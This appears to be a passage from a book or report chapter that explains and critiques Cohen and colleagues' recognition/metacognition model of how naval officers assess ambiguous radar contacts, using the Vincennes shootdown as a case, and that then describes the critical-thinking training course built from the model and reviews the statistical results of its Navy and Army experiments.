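The incident illustrates the theory well but is weak evidence for it. It has the usual limits of a remembered incident, and the researchers selected it to explain their theory. The officer's reasoning gave him a reason to wait, but the radar warning resolved the question on its own. A coordinator who had thought of none of the four explanations would have learned just as much by illuminating the aircraft before firing.

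### Compared with pattern recognition

A pure pattern-recognition account treats expertise as feature matching alone. Cohen and colleagues object that this leaves out how people handle conflicting data, how they change their minds, and when they stop thinking and act. The slow aircraft matched an attack on four features but not on a fifth, so a simple count would have favored firing, whereas in the recognition/metacognition model the single mismatch can prompt further inquiry.

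The recognition/metacognition model differs less sharply from Klein's recognition-primed decision model, in which decision makers already check their recognition by imagining a response and looking for problems with it. Cohen and colleagues extend this check to the assessment behind the response, and explain what prompts the checking and what ends it.

A defender of pattern recognition could also say that the coordinator had a better stock of patterns. If he had seen enough returning pilots with their transponders off, he might have recognized "slow, low, straight and silent" as the pattern of a friendly aircraft. His explanations would then only justify what he had already recognized. The incident cannot rule this out, since he thought of the forgotten transponder at once.

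### Compared with Bayesian updating

Bayesian updating is the standard method in decision theory for revising a probability as evidence comes in. It starts with a prior probability, expressed as odds, and multiplies it by a likelihood ratio for each cue. This ratio is how many times more probable the cue is if the aircraft is hostile than if it is not.

Consider an aircraft like the one in the incident, and suppose that it also ignores calls on the radio. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Before looking at any cue, the officer puts the chance that it is hostile at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The low approach from Iran has a likelihood ratio of 4, and the IFF silence and the radio silence have ratios of 3 each. If the cues are independent, meaning that among hostile aircraft, and likewise among harmless ones, the presence of one cue makes another no more or less likely, then

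1/9 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 4

These are odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that the aircraft is hostile. But the two silences may have one cause, such as an electrical failure or a pilot who has switched everything off. If one silence always comes with the other, the second adds no information, and the officer should count them once:

1/9 × 4 × 3 = 4/3

The chance is now 57%. The higher figure came from wrongly assuming independence, and a Bayesian who includes the shared cause in his model also gets 57%. But Bayes' rule includes no procedure for noticing that the assumption is doubtful. Critiquing can reveal the shared cause, since an officer who wonders how a friendly aircraft could be silent on both channels may well think of an electrical failure. He can then use Bayes' rule to give that possibility the right weight.

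Cohen and colleagues see their model as more of a rival to decision theory than this. They argue that decision theory is inadequate both as a description of how people make decisions and as a standard for good ones. They criticize its inputs, its treatment of conflict and its output.

#### Inputs

Decision theory requires a list of hypotheses and possible observations in advance, with a number for the effect of each observation, but people in a combat center discover new possibilities as they go. Marvin Cohen had developed this point in a chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (1993), edited by Klein, Orasanu and colleagues. He also conceded there that a sufficiently complex Bayesian model could reproduce the reasoning he was defending. The model would need to cover every combination of the hypothesis with the assumptions behind the evidence. One hypothesis and ten yes-or-no assumptions make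 2,048 combinations. Nobody can work through them all in three minutes, but that human limit does not make the answer wrong for a person or computer that could.

#### Conflict

According to Cohen and colleagues, decision theory averages conflicting evidence, whereas experienced people treat a conflict as a sign that one of their beliefs is false. Strictly, Bayes' rule multiplies rather than averages, but the criticism is partly right, because a probability of 50% can result from strong evidence on both sides or from no evidence, and the number alone does not show which. An officer needs to know which it is, because strong evidence on both sides suggests that one of the reports is mistaken and worth checking.

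One of Cohen's examples is less persuasive. Two doctors disagree about whether a child has mumps or measles, and both give a small probability to some third disease. He argues that a Bayesian calculation would fully support the third disease, which neither doctor takes seriously. That absurd result comes from each doctor's certainty that the other is wrong. If each gives his own diagnosis 99%, the third disease 1% and the other doctor's diagnosis zero, multiplying the probabilities eliminates both mumps and measles. If each instead allows a 1% chance that the other is right, and the three diseases were equally likely to begin with, the third disease ends up at about 0.5%.

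#### Output

Decision theory compares what each action would lead to if the aircraft is hostile and if it is not. This answers the last complaint, that nobody can plan for an aircraft that is 70% hostile because the real aircraft is either hostile or not. Under this comparison, holding fire while preparing to defend the ship, which is roughly what the coordinator did, can easily be better than either shooting or ignoring the aircraft. The quick test is a comparison of the same kind, between the expected benefit of more thinking and the harm from delay.

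His four explanations also have a Bayesian interpretation. The less often attackers fly slowly, the more strongly slow speed counts against an attack, and each explanation he ruled out made an attacker less likely to fly slowly. If slow speed is four times as common among harmless aircraft as among attackers, it reduces the probability of an attack from 57% to 25%.

The authors therefore have a good case that officers cannot do these calculations at their consoles, and that the hardest part is finding the right assumptions to use. They have not shown that an officer who disagrees with a well-built Bayesian model should trust his own answer over the model's.

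### The case for explaining away evidence

The theory's most controversial claim, which Cohen made in his 1993 chapter, is that explaining away evidence that does not fit a hypothesis is often reasonable. Psychologists usually treat this as confirmation bias.

Cohen began from the Quine-Duhem thesis in the philosophy of science, which holds that a hypothesis leads to a prediction only with the help of other beliefs. When the prediction fails, one of those beliefs may be at fault instead of the hypothesis. In his example, an Army intelligence officer has evidence that the enemy will attack at a certain place. The officer expects to see artillery moving forward, but aerial photographs show none. The enemy might be skipping the usual barrage to achieve surprise, or might have guns elsewhere with enough range. The guns might also be broken, or hidden by trees, weather or camouflage. These explanations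 are all plausible, so the officer may be right to keep his assessment. People routinely judge reports by what they already believe, as when they doubt a stranger who says there is an elephant in the next room.

A person who dropped every belief at the first contrary fact would do no better. Cohen called this a "disbelief bias" and thought it would cripple science. It would also cripple a combat center. In an ambiguous encounter, almost every explanation conflicts with some of the evidence, so an officer who rejects each one at its first conflict will reject the true one along with the rest.

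One objection is that this reasoning excuses the error made aboard Vincennes. The tactical information coordinator could have justified discounting the airliner's Mode III reply because, as Admiral Crowe later pointed out, an attacker might send any code or none. An attacking pilot might also have kept his radar off to avoid detection. Each piece of contrary evidence could be reasonably explained on its own, even though the aircraft was in fact an airliner.

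Cohen replies that the mistake is explaining away too much. He argues that people should keep track of their "cumulative doubt" and look for a different story once it grows large enough. In 1998, Cohen and colleagues compared explaining away evidence to stretching a spring. Each time a person explains away conflicting evidence, the spring stretches further, until it snaps back and all of that evidence counts as conflicting again. A long series of observations can therefore overturn a belief even if the person had managed to read each one as consistent with it.

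Freeman and Cohen give a military example of the strain building up. An officer expects the enemy to make a diversionary attack in the north and the main attack in the south. Then three surprising things happen: a bridge in front of the enemy's southern force is destroyed, apparently by that force, the enemy's radios go silent, and reinforcements arrive in the north. He can explain each one, but three unrelated explanations are unlikely to all be correct. He might do better to explain two of the surprises by one cause, such as his own side's bombing, which could have destroyed both the bridge and the enemy's radio facilities. If two enemy regiments then move from south to north, even this simpler account may become too hard to believe. He should then switch to expecting the main attack in the north, and explain the evidence that had pointed south.

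Probabilities make this advice more precise. If three independent explanations each have a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 12.5%. If a shared cause with a 40% chance of being true can replace two of them, the chance of the whole account rises to 20%. Whether 20% is good enough depends on how likely the rival story is, so the officer needs to construct one.

The spring would probably not have saved Flight 655. It responds only to conflicts that a person notices. The most important evidence against an attack was that the aircraft was climbing, but Captain Rogers was told it was descending. The other contrary evidence was spread among several people, each of whom had perhaps one conflict to explain away, so no one's doubts had much chance to accumulate. Cohen's defense is reasonable for one person who has all the evidence, but a crew would also need a way to pool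 its doubts.

Another awkward consequence of the defense is that two officers could follow Cohen's advice, receive the same information in a different order, and disagree about whether to fire. Cohen accepted that people may interpret two conflicting facts differently depending on which came first.

### What would refute the model

Cohen and colleagues do not say how much strain is too much, which makes the theory hard to test. Whether an officer keeps or abandons his story, one can explain the choice afterward by saying that the strain was bearable or too great. To predict when someone will change his mind, researchers would first have to measure the strain separately, for example by asking other officers to rate how plausible each explanation is.

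Other parts of the model make firmer predictions. If people do apply the quick test, they should question their assessments more when they have time, when a mistake would have serious consequences and when the situation is odd, and should largely stop when any of these conditions is missing. It would count against the model if experienced officers checked as much in every case. The spring analogy implies that people lose little confidence over the first few conflicting facts and then suddenly switch assessments, while a simple Bayesian model implies that confidence changes with each new fact. Recordings of officers thinking aloud could show whether they look for gaps first, then conflicts and then weak assumptions.

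The developers tested part of the quick test themselves, separately from any training. Freeman, Cohen and Thompson (1998), in *Time-Stressed Decision-Making in the Cockpit*, had 41 airline pilots fly scenarios in which they might need to divert to another airport, and varied how long they had to decide. The most experienced pilots adjusted most to the time available. They diverted fairly early when time was short, and later or not at all when it was plentiful. Experienced pilots also did more to fill gaps in their information and test their assumptions. The adjustment to available time fits the first condition of the quick test, but the researchers did not report varying the other two conditions. They also could not assign experience, so the experienced pilots may have differed from the others in other ways.

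Cohen's 1993 chapter cites earlier evidence that people can control the habit of explaining away conflicting evidence. Martin Tolcott and a colleague found that people were less prone to read new evidence as support for their existing view after just being briefed about that tendency. In later work, Tolcott's group found that people who had to choose which evidence to look at were less likely to interpret conflicting evidence as confirming their view than people who were given it. Both results suggest that how people approach a problem affects how they treat conflicting evidence, which the model requires, but they don't show that people keep a running total of their doubts.

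In *An Empirical Examination of Metacognitive Models of Situation Assessment*, 76 naval officers drew weighted diagrams of how they believed tactical decisions work, then sorted tactical situations into categories and rated the situations' similarity. Two of the four links that the researchers examined in the diagrams were associated with performance on some of these tasks, so the officers' ideas about their own thinking had some connection with how they assessed situations. The study does not test the model's mechanism, however, because the officers were not critiquing and correcting an assessment under time pressure.

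The developers also built a computer version of the model. By 1998 they were comparing how it learned naval air defense with how people learned it, and Cohen and colleagues still listed further tests of the model as future work. *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battle Command* (Riedel, Morath and McGonigle, 2001) includes a later simulation by Cohen and two co-workers, which combined rapid recognition with limited attention and critical thinking. They proposed it as the basis for a training system. A working program shows that the theory is specific enough to be written as instructions. To find out whether officers think this way, researchers would still have to vary time, stakes and familiarity separately and record when the officers began to question what they had recognized.

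## What the critical-thinking training taught

Cohen and colleagues at the research company Cognitive Technologies designed the critical-thinking course, which turned the checks in the recognition/metacognition model into exercises that an instructor could run in a morning. Its four segments taught officers to build and test a story about a contact, recognize what a complete story of an attack contains, look for hidden assumptions, and decide when to stop thinking and act.

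### Running the course

In each segment, the instructor gives a short talk and takes questions, and the officers also have a written text. They then play the tactical action officer in a realistic scenario. Cohen and colleagues taught classes of five or six and tried two versions. In the 90-minute version, the class talked through practice scenarios with the instructor. The other version took four hours over two sessions and included four scenarios in the DEFTT simulator.

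In the simulator, each officer made his own judgments. The instructor gave hints during the scenario, sometimes as questions, such as what a friendly pilot would be doing differently, and led a discussion afterward. The designers adapted the program's existing scenarios by removing some tracks and making the intent of others harder to judge, usually by copying an incident from the interviews. These changes gave officers time and reason to think, but they also removed much of the work of keeping track of many contacts, which had caused many of the errors in the San Diego laboratory's baseline experiment.

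Students need to know the work already, because the exercises help officers question their assessment of a situation but don't teach them to recognize situations. An instructor adapting the course to another field would begin by interviewing people with different amounts of experience about difficult incidents. These incidents can then serve as examples, exercises and test questions.

The US Army's staff college ran a longer course that included a lesson on hidden assumptions. Fallesen, Michel and colleagues (1996), in *Practical Thinking*, reported that its instructors could explore the skills more thoroughly with 8 to 12 students than with 18. Some lessons also had so much material that little time remained for practice. The Navy course's 90-minute version could also leave too little time for practice, because each segment gets only about 22 minutes, including the talk, if the instructor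 divides the time equally.

Cohen's group had also developed a version for Army officers, with more emphasis on hidden assumptions and surprising events. *Methods for training cognitive skills in battlefield situation assessment* (Freeman and Cohen, 1997) presents the materials for that version as a 79-page handbook.

### Building and testing a story

The opening segment introduces STEP, which stands for Story, Test, Evaluate and Plan. An officer begins with the first assessment that comes to mind and builds a story of what must already have happened, what should be happening now and what will happen next if that assessment is true. He tests the story against what he has observed and tries to explain anything that doesn't fit. He then evaluates the story by asking whether those explanations are believable. If they are not, he starts again with a different assessment. Meanwhile, he plans for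 the possibility that his best story is wrong.

Instructors demonstrate the cycle with real incidents, including one in the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya. A track appeared on a ship's radar at close range, heading for the ship. Its speed suggested a military aircraft, and it did not answer radio warnings. After two miles it began to circle.

The tactical action officer suspected an attack and built a story to explain it. Libya had a motive, since Muammar Gaddafi claimed the gulf as Libyan territory. The pilot could have left a Libyan base, flown low and turned straight toward the ship, hoping to attack before its crew was ready. But an attacker should then have kept coming, and the aircraft was circling. It was also sending out no electronic signals.

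The officer kept the story at this point by supposing that the pilot had come to find a target and that his radar had then broken, which would explain both the silence and the circling. He admitted that this explanation "wasn't too good". An attacker whose radar had failed would have little reason to circle in plain view of a warship.

The captain therefore tried a different story, in which the aircraft was friendly, its radio was off or broken, and the pilot was flying the triangular pattern that identified a friendly aircraft returning to the battle group. This story also conflicted with the evidence, because the track did not look much like a triangle. The captain explained the conflict by deciding that the pilot "was doing a spectacularly lousy job of drawing that triangle", as the tactical action officer put it.

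Both stories required broken equipment. The captain's also required a badly flown maneuver, so it did not rest on fewer assumptions. He preferred it because he found a clumsy friendly pilot more believable than an attacker who stopped to circle. STEP depends on such judgments of plausibility, and an officer who knows little about how pilots behave may make them badly.

The captain kept watching the aircraft and had the relevant weapons readied in case he was wrong. The STEP summary given to trainees recommends planning around a story's weakest assumptions. The weakest assumption here was probably that the aircraft was flying a triangle badly, so a turn back toward the ship would have been a good reason to reconsider.

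Knowing that the aircraft was friendly makes the captain's reasoning look more conclusive than it was. Nothing he had observed ruled out an attack, so his preparations were valuable because they would have protected the ship if he had chosen the wrong story.

### The parts of a hostile story

An officer can test a story more thoroughly if he knows what it should contain. In the interviews, experienced officers who suspected an attack tended to consider the same issues, and Cohen and colleagues arranged these into a template. It covers the causes of an attack (goals, opportunity and capability) and the actions needed to carry it out (finding the target, approaching it and attacking).

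| Part of the story | What the officer asks | Example of evidence against an attack | How it could still be an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Why would this country want to attack a US ship? | There is no intelligence about a planned attack. | The pilot is seizing a sudden chance. |
| Opportunity | Why this ship and not another target? | The aircraft flies past a US command ship that is at least as valuable and easier to reach. | The pilot has not detected the command ship, or has an unknown reason to prefer this one. |
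| Capability | Why use this aircraft or boat? | A helicopter, gunboat or light aircraft is approaching an Aegis cruiser. | The country does not want to lose anything more expensive, or the attack is a suicide mission. |
| Localization | How did the attacker find the ship? | The aircraft turned toward the ship from too far away to have detected it. | Someone else passed on the ship's position, or the aircraft has better equipment than expected. |
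| Approach | How is the attacker getting into position quickly and without being seen? | The aircraft is flying too slowly or too high. | The pilot is still looking for his target. |
| Attack | How will the attacker strike once in position? | The aircraft is sending out no radar signals. | The pilot intends to fire blind. |

A missing or awkward piece of the story counts against an attack but does not disprove it, because the officer may be able to explain it. He then has to test the explanation or judge how plausible it is. Likewise, a nearby flagship gives an enemy a good reason to attack but does not show that an approaching aircraft means to do so. The officer has to judge the story as a whole. He has good grounds to suspect an attack if the facts fit the template easily, or if he has confirmed the assumptions needed to make them fit. He has grounds to doubt the story if it needs many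 unusual assumptions that he has not tested.

One practice scenario shows how much a country's goals can affect an officer's decision. Iranian F-4 fighters approach quickly, and trainees usually hold their fire under the rules of engagement. Later in the scenario, an Iranian boat fires on them. When a similar group of F-4s then approaches, most trainees decide to engage, although under a literal reading of the rules they should still hold their fire.

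The trainees may be right, since the boat's attack is evidence of hostility. But Vincennes was also fighting Iranian boats when the airliner approached, so an instructor could use that case to show why the other parts of the template matter. Iran had a motive, and its patrol plane could have passed on the ship's position. But F-14s were poorly suited to attacking ships, and the aircraft was climbing and sending out no radar signals. Three of the template's six parts therefore needed explaining, although the captain was told the aircraft was descending, so he could have noticed only two of them.

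Officers also practice building stories about other intentions. In one exercise, the instructor asks the class to imagine that an aircraft is on a search and rescue mission and to describe what led to it, what the aircraft is doing now and what it will do next. He writes the suggestions on a whiteboard and draws arrows from causes to effects. One class decided that there would have to be something in the water to rescue, and that nearby fighting must not make a rescue too dangerous. They expected the country carrying out the rescue to send the most suitable aircraft available, but not so soon that the rescue looked staged. They also expected the pilot to fly at a speed and height suitable for searching, and to explain his mission if someone called him on the radio.

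Officers can build similar stories about a lost friendly aircraft, a provocation or harassment. An instructor might add an airliner that took off late. These alternatives matter because an officer who practiced only with the hostile template might become better at seeing attacks than at ruling them out.

### The crystal ball technique

A story can seem convincing because the officer has not noticed what it assumes. Asking him how confident he is does not solve this problem, since he cannot allow for an assumption he has missed. Cohen and colleagues also point to research showing that people, including experts, tend to be overconfident when they estimate such probabilities directly. The crystal ball technique instead makes an officer search for ways he could be wrong. It has four steps:

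1. Choose an important conclusion, such as what a contact intends to do.
2. Imagine that an infallible crystal ball has shown the conclusion to be wrong, even though the evidence for it is real.
3. Explain how the conclusion could be wrong despite that evidence.
4. Imagine that this explanation is wrong too, and go back to step 3. Stop when the list seems to represent the main ways in which the conclusion could fail.

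Each explanation exposes an assumption in the original argument. For example, an officer who concludes that an aircraft is too far away to have found his ship is assuming that nobody told the pilot where to look.

#### Two circling fighters

The class practices on an incident in the Strait of Hormuz. An Aegis cruiser was escorting a flagship when two Iranian fighters took off, and the crew used a brief radar transmission to identify them as F-4s. Such aircraft normally patrolled north or south along the coast, but these circled their airport. The circles gradually widened until the fighters were coming within weapons range of the cruiser. They kept their search radar on throughout. Later, whenever they pointed toward the cruiser, they locked onto it with fire-control radar, the kind used to aim weapons.

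The captain's first thought was that this was not an attack. He expected attackers to come in fast and low, but these pilots were circling in daylight where he could see them. Their behavior did not fit a routine patrol either, and much of the hostile template fit. Iran had a motive, and the flagship was a valuable target. The aircraft carried anti-ship missiles and were moving into a position to use them. The constant radar was also suspicious, because the captain believed Iran could not maintain its equipment well enough to run it routinely for so long. The rules of engagement already permitted him to fire because the fighters had locked onto his ship.

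The instructor first says that the crystal ball has shown the aircraft to be hostile, then asks why they would be circling. Someone usually suggests that they plan to fire a long-range weapon. The instructor rules that out and asks for another explanation. Trainees may then suggest that the fighters are distracting the cruiser from another attack, waiting for other aircraft to join them, or finding targets for someone else. They may also suggest that the fighters' radar works better at high altitude, or that one of them has rudder trouble.

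The instructor then reverses the exercise. The crystal ball now shows that the aircraft are not hostile, and the class has to explain the circling and the radar. The pilots could be testing their radar, or signaling to the airport because their radio has failed. They could also be testing how US ships apply their rules of engagement, or harassing them. The captain in the real incident decided it was harassment. He held his fire but ordered the ship's defensive systems to a high state of readiness.

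The lists of explanations show the captain what he would have to believe under each assessment. If he thinks the fighters are hostile, he has to accept that at least one of the hostile explanations, or something like it, is true. The exercise does not determine which assessment is right, because a class can find plausible explanations for both. A longer list does not settle the question either, since its length depends partly on how inventive the trainees are.

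Several unlikely explanations can add up to a serious possibility. Suppose a captain can think of five mutually exclusive ways circling fighters could be hostile, each with a 4% chance of being true. He could reasonably dismiss each one on its own, but together they amount to a 20% chance of an attack. That would be too little to justify firing but more than enough to justify preparing the ship's defenses.

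#### Using the list

An Army class exercise shows what officers can do with the explanations they find. One officer was certain that the enemy would cross a river at a particular point, because it was nearby, shallow and well concealed. Freeman and Cohen list nine ways the class found that he could be wrong, along with a response to each:

- The enemy might have expected or detected the defending force and gone elsewhere, so the defenders could hide their movements or wait somewhere else until the last moment.
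- The officer might have missed other good crossing sites, so he could consult a river-crossing specialist or watch for enemy movement toward them.
- The enemy might have equipment good enough to cross almost anywhere, which the officer could ask intelligence staff to check.
- The enemy might not need to cross at all, so the officer could prepare a contingency plan.
- The enemy might fly troops over the river, which the officer could accept as a known risk.

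He could dismiss the remaining explanations as implausible or harmless. He kept the original assessment, but the plan based on it was now better. Officers can also apply the technique directly to a plan by imagining that they have carried it out and it has failed.

Used this way, the crystal ball raises some doubts that the officer can act on, by making a check or taking a precaution, even if he never changes his mind. A naval officer has fewer options when a contact is minutes away, but he can still change course, send a warning or ready a weapon.

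### Clinging to a hypothesis and dropping it too soon

The designers wanted to correct two opposite faults, committing to a hypothesis too early and losing confidence at the first surprise and dropping a hypothesis that was right. Cohen, Freeman and colleagues (1996), in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, warned that the second can be just as bad, because the officer may have misinterpreted the surprising event rather than the situation.

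In their Army course, the instructor addressed overconfidence by asking officers to recall a time when they had felt completely certain, then using the crystal ball to question that certainty. The instructor also asked about a time when something unexpected had happened and whether there had been any warning. Officers typically remembered clear signs that they had disregarded. This is a good way to start a discussion, but hindsight may have made the signs seem clearer than they were.

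The officers then learned a routine for handling surprises. They noticed the unexpected event, tried to explain it under their current assessment, and judged how reliable that explanation was. If there had been earlier surprises, they looked for the simplest believable explanation that covered all the surprises. If they could not find one, they changed their assessment and began again.

The instructor also uses the crystal ball in reverse here, insisting that the original assessment is correct despite the conflicting event and asking the class to explain how. Freeman and Cohen suggest that trainees who run out of ideas go through the Army's standard planning headings: mission, enemy, troops, terrain and weather, and time available.

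Officers can overuse this exercise. A master plan of deception could explain almost any surprise, and Cohen and colleagues warned trainees that such an account may be simple but not convincing. They advised an officer who abandons an assessment to set it aside completely and look for the single explanation that best accounts for all the surprises. He then has to explain the evidence for his old assessment just as carefully.

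An instructor needs both to ask trainees to defend their current assessment and to challenge it. Only asking for a defense would train them in premature commitment, while only challenging the assessment would encourage them to give up sound judgments. The routine does not show an officer which mistake he is making, so he still has to compare the explanations his assessment needs with those a rival assessment would need.

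### When to stop thinking

Officers who have learned to question every assessment could keep questioning while a missile approaches. The last segment therefore teaches them to apply the quick test, the model's check on time, stakes and familiarity. Cohen and colleagues said explicitly that an officer should not accept extreme risk to his own ship to avoid engaging a contact.

Most of this segment covers how experienced officers make those judgments, including their habit of estimating the time left from a particular enemy's past behavior. Suppose an aircraft is approaching at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. Its missile has a listed range of 40 miles, but its pilots have never launched from farther than 24. An officer who relies on their record gains two minutes, but he spends them within range of the missile, so he needs to have a response ready.

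The designers also expected people to worry that the course would make officers less confident and less decisive. They gave three reasons why it should not:

- Officers learn to use critical thinking only when time, stakes and uncertainty justify it.
- They can stop at any point and act on their best current assessment.
- They learn that every assessment in an ambiguous situation has weaknesses, so finding some in their own is not a reason to abandon it.

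The last reason is that an officer can earn confidence by looking for his own mistakes. After the crystal ball exercise, he may believe his original conclusion more strongly than before. The added confidence is justified only if the conclusion is sound, so the developers' experiments had to measure accuracy as well as confidence.

Time is also a problem for the exercises. Freeman and Cohen found that the crystal ball exercise usually took less than five minutes, which is fast for a planning staff but may be longer than Captain Rogers had aboard Vincennes. The course therefore had to make the exercise a habit. Cohen and colleagues report that trainees began to think of exceptions without the crystal ball after about 30 minutes of practice, though they were still in a classroom and knew that the instructor wanted exceptions.

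### Training a team

Cohen and colleagues also developed a team version of the course, which could help a crew like that of the Vincennes share its doubts. Leaders learned to give regular updates that included problems with their current assessment, such as missing, unreliable or conflicting evidence. If a captain tells his team that he cannot explain why an aircraft isn't sending out radar signals, someone who knows a reason is more likely to speak up. Team members also learned to act as one another's crystal ball by suggesting other ways to interpret the evidence.

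Johnston and colleagues later adapted the critical-thinking material for six-person combat-center teams. Giving teams all of the program's training would have taken about twelve and a half hours, so they concentrated on decision making and teamwork. Each student first spent two and a half hours on a computer-based course in decision making, with seven modules, short combat-center scenarios and built-in tests. After a half-hour workshop on teamwork, the team practiced in the simulator for another two and a half hours. An instructor led the review of the first scenario. For the second, the student playing the captain ran the briefing and most of the review. Cohen continued to work on team training, and *Training teams to take initiative* (Cohen and Thompson, 2001) covers critical thinking in novel situations.

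The team version fits the events of 3 July 1988 better than the individual course does. Under the team method, after an officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, Rogers's next update would have included that possibility and the evidence for and against it. The people watching the altitude readouts would then have had a reason to check them.

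## The developers' experiments with Navy and Army officers

The developers tested the course in two experiments at Navy schools and one at Army posts. When asked for evidence against an assessment, trained officers listed more of it. Their judgments also came closer to an expert's in some test scenarios, but not in others.

Marvin Cohen led all three experiments. He and colleagues published the Army experiment in 1996 and reported the Navy experiments together in 1998.

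| | Newport | Monterey | Army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Surface Warfare Officers School, Rhode Island | Naval Postgraduate School, California | Fort Lewis (trained officers) and Fort Riley (controls) |
| Officers | 40 trained, 20 controls | 35 trained, no controls | 43, of whom the researchers analyzed 29 trained and 8 controls |
| Background | All Navy; 92% had worked in a combat information center | 51% Navy; 46% had worked in a combat information center or a similar post | Mostly captains and majors |
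| Average service | 9.5 years | 9.5 years | 10 years (trained), 13.25 years (controls) |
| Training | 90 minutes, with scenarios for class discussion | 4 hours, with practice in the DEFTT simulator | 90 minutes, with written examples and class exercises |
| Schedule | One 8-hour day | Five 2-hour sessions over two weeks | One session of about 3.5 hours |
| Test | Simulator scenarios with pauses | Simulator scenarios with pauses | Written problems |

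The Newport controls spent the training period taking psychological tests, hearing a lecture on problem solving and discussing difficult problems in their jobs. They had as much practice with the tests as the trained officers did, so practice alone cannot explain a difference between the groups.

Practice could explain some of the improvement at Monterey, where every officer received the training. It had improved teams' performance in the San Diego laboratory's pilot sessions. The Monterey officers also had much to learn about the task, since only 14% had served as a tactical action officer, compared with 32% at Newport. Helsdingen, Van den Bosch and colleagues later used control groups in two field studies of similar instruction, reported in *The effects of Critical Thinking Instruction on Training Complex Decision Making*.

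### The paused-scenario test

In both Navy experiments, officers received a briefing on the political background and the forces in the area. Each officer then sat at a computer that imitated a combat-center console and listened to simulated voice reports. Nearly every contact was labeled "unknown" and did not answer IFF challenges.

The officers worked alone and could only watch and listen. They could not maneuver the ship, fire, challenge a contact or call anyone, because those actions would have changed the scenario for the others in the room. The experimenters paused each scenario three times and handed out a booklet with five tasks:

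1. Assess the intent of a contact chosen by the experimenters, and defend the assessment.
2. List other possible intentions and give a level of confidence in each.
3. Choose an assessment you disagree with and defend it.
4. List the evidence against an assessment chosen by the experimenters, then defend that assessment anyway.
5. Describe what you would do now.

Until the scenario stopped, the officers did not know which contact they would be asked about. They took one scenario before the training period and a different one afterward, and the experimenters reversed the order for some groups in case one was harder.

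### Evidence, alternatives and plans

The table gives the average results per pause. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant (p < .05) if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

| Measure | Newport: controls and trained officers | Monterey: before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for the officer's own assessment | 6.5% more among trained officers | 5.12 and 6.26 (up 22%, p = .001) |
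| Arguments for an assessment he disagreed with | 8.6% more among trained officers (p = .09 for both kinds of argument together) | 3.01 and 4.31 (up 43%, p = .001) |
| Items of conflicting evidence | 0.9 and 1.4 (up 52%, p = .015) | 1.6 and 2.6 (up 58%, p < .001) |
| Explanations of conflicting evidence | 0.40 and 0.68 (up 70%, not significant) | 2.57 and 3.25 (up 27%, p < .001) |
| Alternative assessments | 3.3 and 3.6 (up 9%, p = .14) | 2.69 and 3.79 (up 41%, p < .001) |
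| Officers with a contingency plan for engaging | 6% and 13% (p = .005) | Not analyzed |

The most important result for premature commitment is that trained officers at Newport identified more conflicting evidence, about half an item more per pause than the controls. They found more whether or not they agreed with the assessment they had to criticize. Training that only helped officers find fault with assessments they already rejected would not have addressed premature commitment.

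At Monterey, officers also considered a wider range of evidence. Before training, 61% of their arguments concerned a contact's past and present movements, such as its speed and altitude. After training, 51% did, and the officers wrote more about every other part of the hostile-intent template, including the country's goals and how the contact could have found the ship.

Officers could have produced longer lists by writing down weaker ideas. To check this, Cohen and colleagues had a retired naval officer rate the Monterey arguments without knowing whether they were written before or after training. The average rating barely changed, from 5.3 to 5.4 on a 10-point scale. His ratings of the alternative assessments fell by 3%, which was not significant. The officers had therefore produced more arguments and alternatives of about the same quality.

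The officers improved more at finding conflicting evidence than at explaining it. The Monterey officers gave about 1.6 explanations for each item of conflicting evidence before training and about 1.25 afterward. The drop is not necessarily a failure, because the course also taught officers not to explain away every conflict.

The result for contingency plans is statistically strong, but few officers wrote such plans. At an average pause, about five of the 40 trained officers at Newport stated in advance what would make them engage a contact, compared with about one of the 20 controls. Most trained officers wrote no such plan, although the course they had just taken recommended one.

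Some of the percentages in the 1998 summary table are unreliable. The table lists a 217% increase in contingency planning, but a rise from 6 to 13 is an increase of 117%. It also lists a 26% increase in explanations at Newport, while the text gives 70%.

#### Confidence

To check whether the course had made officers hesitant, Cohen and colleagues measured how much more confident each officer was in his preferred assessment than in his second choice. At Newport, the gap was 12.5% larger among trained officers, but the difference was not significant. At Monterey, it grew by 20% (p = .055). Neither result is evidence that training reduced confidence.

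Cohen and colleagues averaged the confidence figures over both test scenarios, but accuracy improved in only one scenario in each experiment. Confidence may also have risen in the scenario where accuracy did not improve.

### Agreement with the expert

Because an officer can list more arguments and still misjudge an aircraft, Cohen and colleagues compared each officer's preferred assessment with that of the retired senior Navy officer who designed the scenarios.

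In one of the two Newport scenarios, 77% of trained officers agreed with him, compared with 43% of controls. In one of the two Monterey scenarios, agreement rose from 60% before training to 81% afterward, although the rise was significant only at the first of the three pauses. Training made no difference in the other scenario at each school. Averaged over both scenarios, agreement was 42% higher in relative terms at Newport and 18% higher at Monterey. These averages are a better guide to the effect of training, because the researchers chose to highlight the more successful scenarios after seeing the results.

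The comparisons also involve fewer people than took part in the experiments. Each officer took only one scenario after the training period, so the 77% and 43% at Newport come from about 20 trained officers and 10 controls. At Monterey, different officers took a given scenario before and after training, so the rise from 60% to 81% compares two groups of about 17 people each. Cohen and colleagues report p = .013 for the Newport result, but the chi-square value and degrees of freedom printed beside it give a weaker p of about .04.

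#### The search-and-rescue scenario

In the Newport scenario where training helped, an approaching contact might have been taking part in a search and rescue, or using the rescue as cover for an attack. Officers in the control group were more likely than trained officers to judge the contact hostile, and more often proposed sending fighters toward it and illuminating it with radar. Trained officers more often proposed helping with the rescue, as the expert did. Cohen and colleagues concluded that training had changed the officers' actions along with their assessments, but neither difference in actions was statistically significant (p = .08 for each).

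If the Newport classes did the search-and-rescue exercise, the course itself may have suggested the answer by making a rescue easier for trained officers to recognize, without improving their critical thinking in general. They would then have learned one more pattern, as they would have in a course based on pattern recognition.

A course that simply made officers less suspicious would also have raised their scores in this scenario, but lowered them in one with a real attacker. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to report how often trained officers missed contacts the expert considered hostile and how often they wrongly suspected harmless ones.

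#### Agreement among officers

Cohen and colleagues also measured how much the officers agreed with one another, reasoning that people who judge a situation more accurately should converge on the same answer. Their measure of disagreement was

U = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

where p(x) is the share of officers who chose assessment x. U is zero if everyone chooses the same assessment, and log 2 if the group splits evenly between two.

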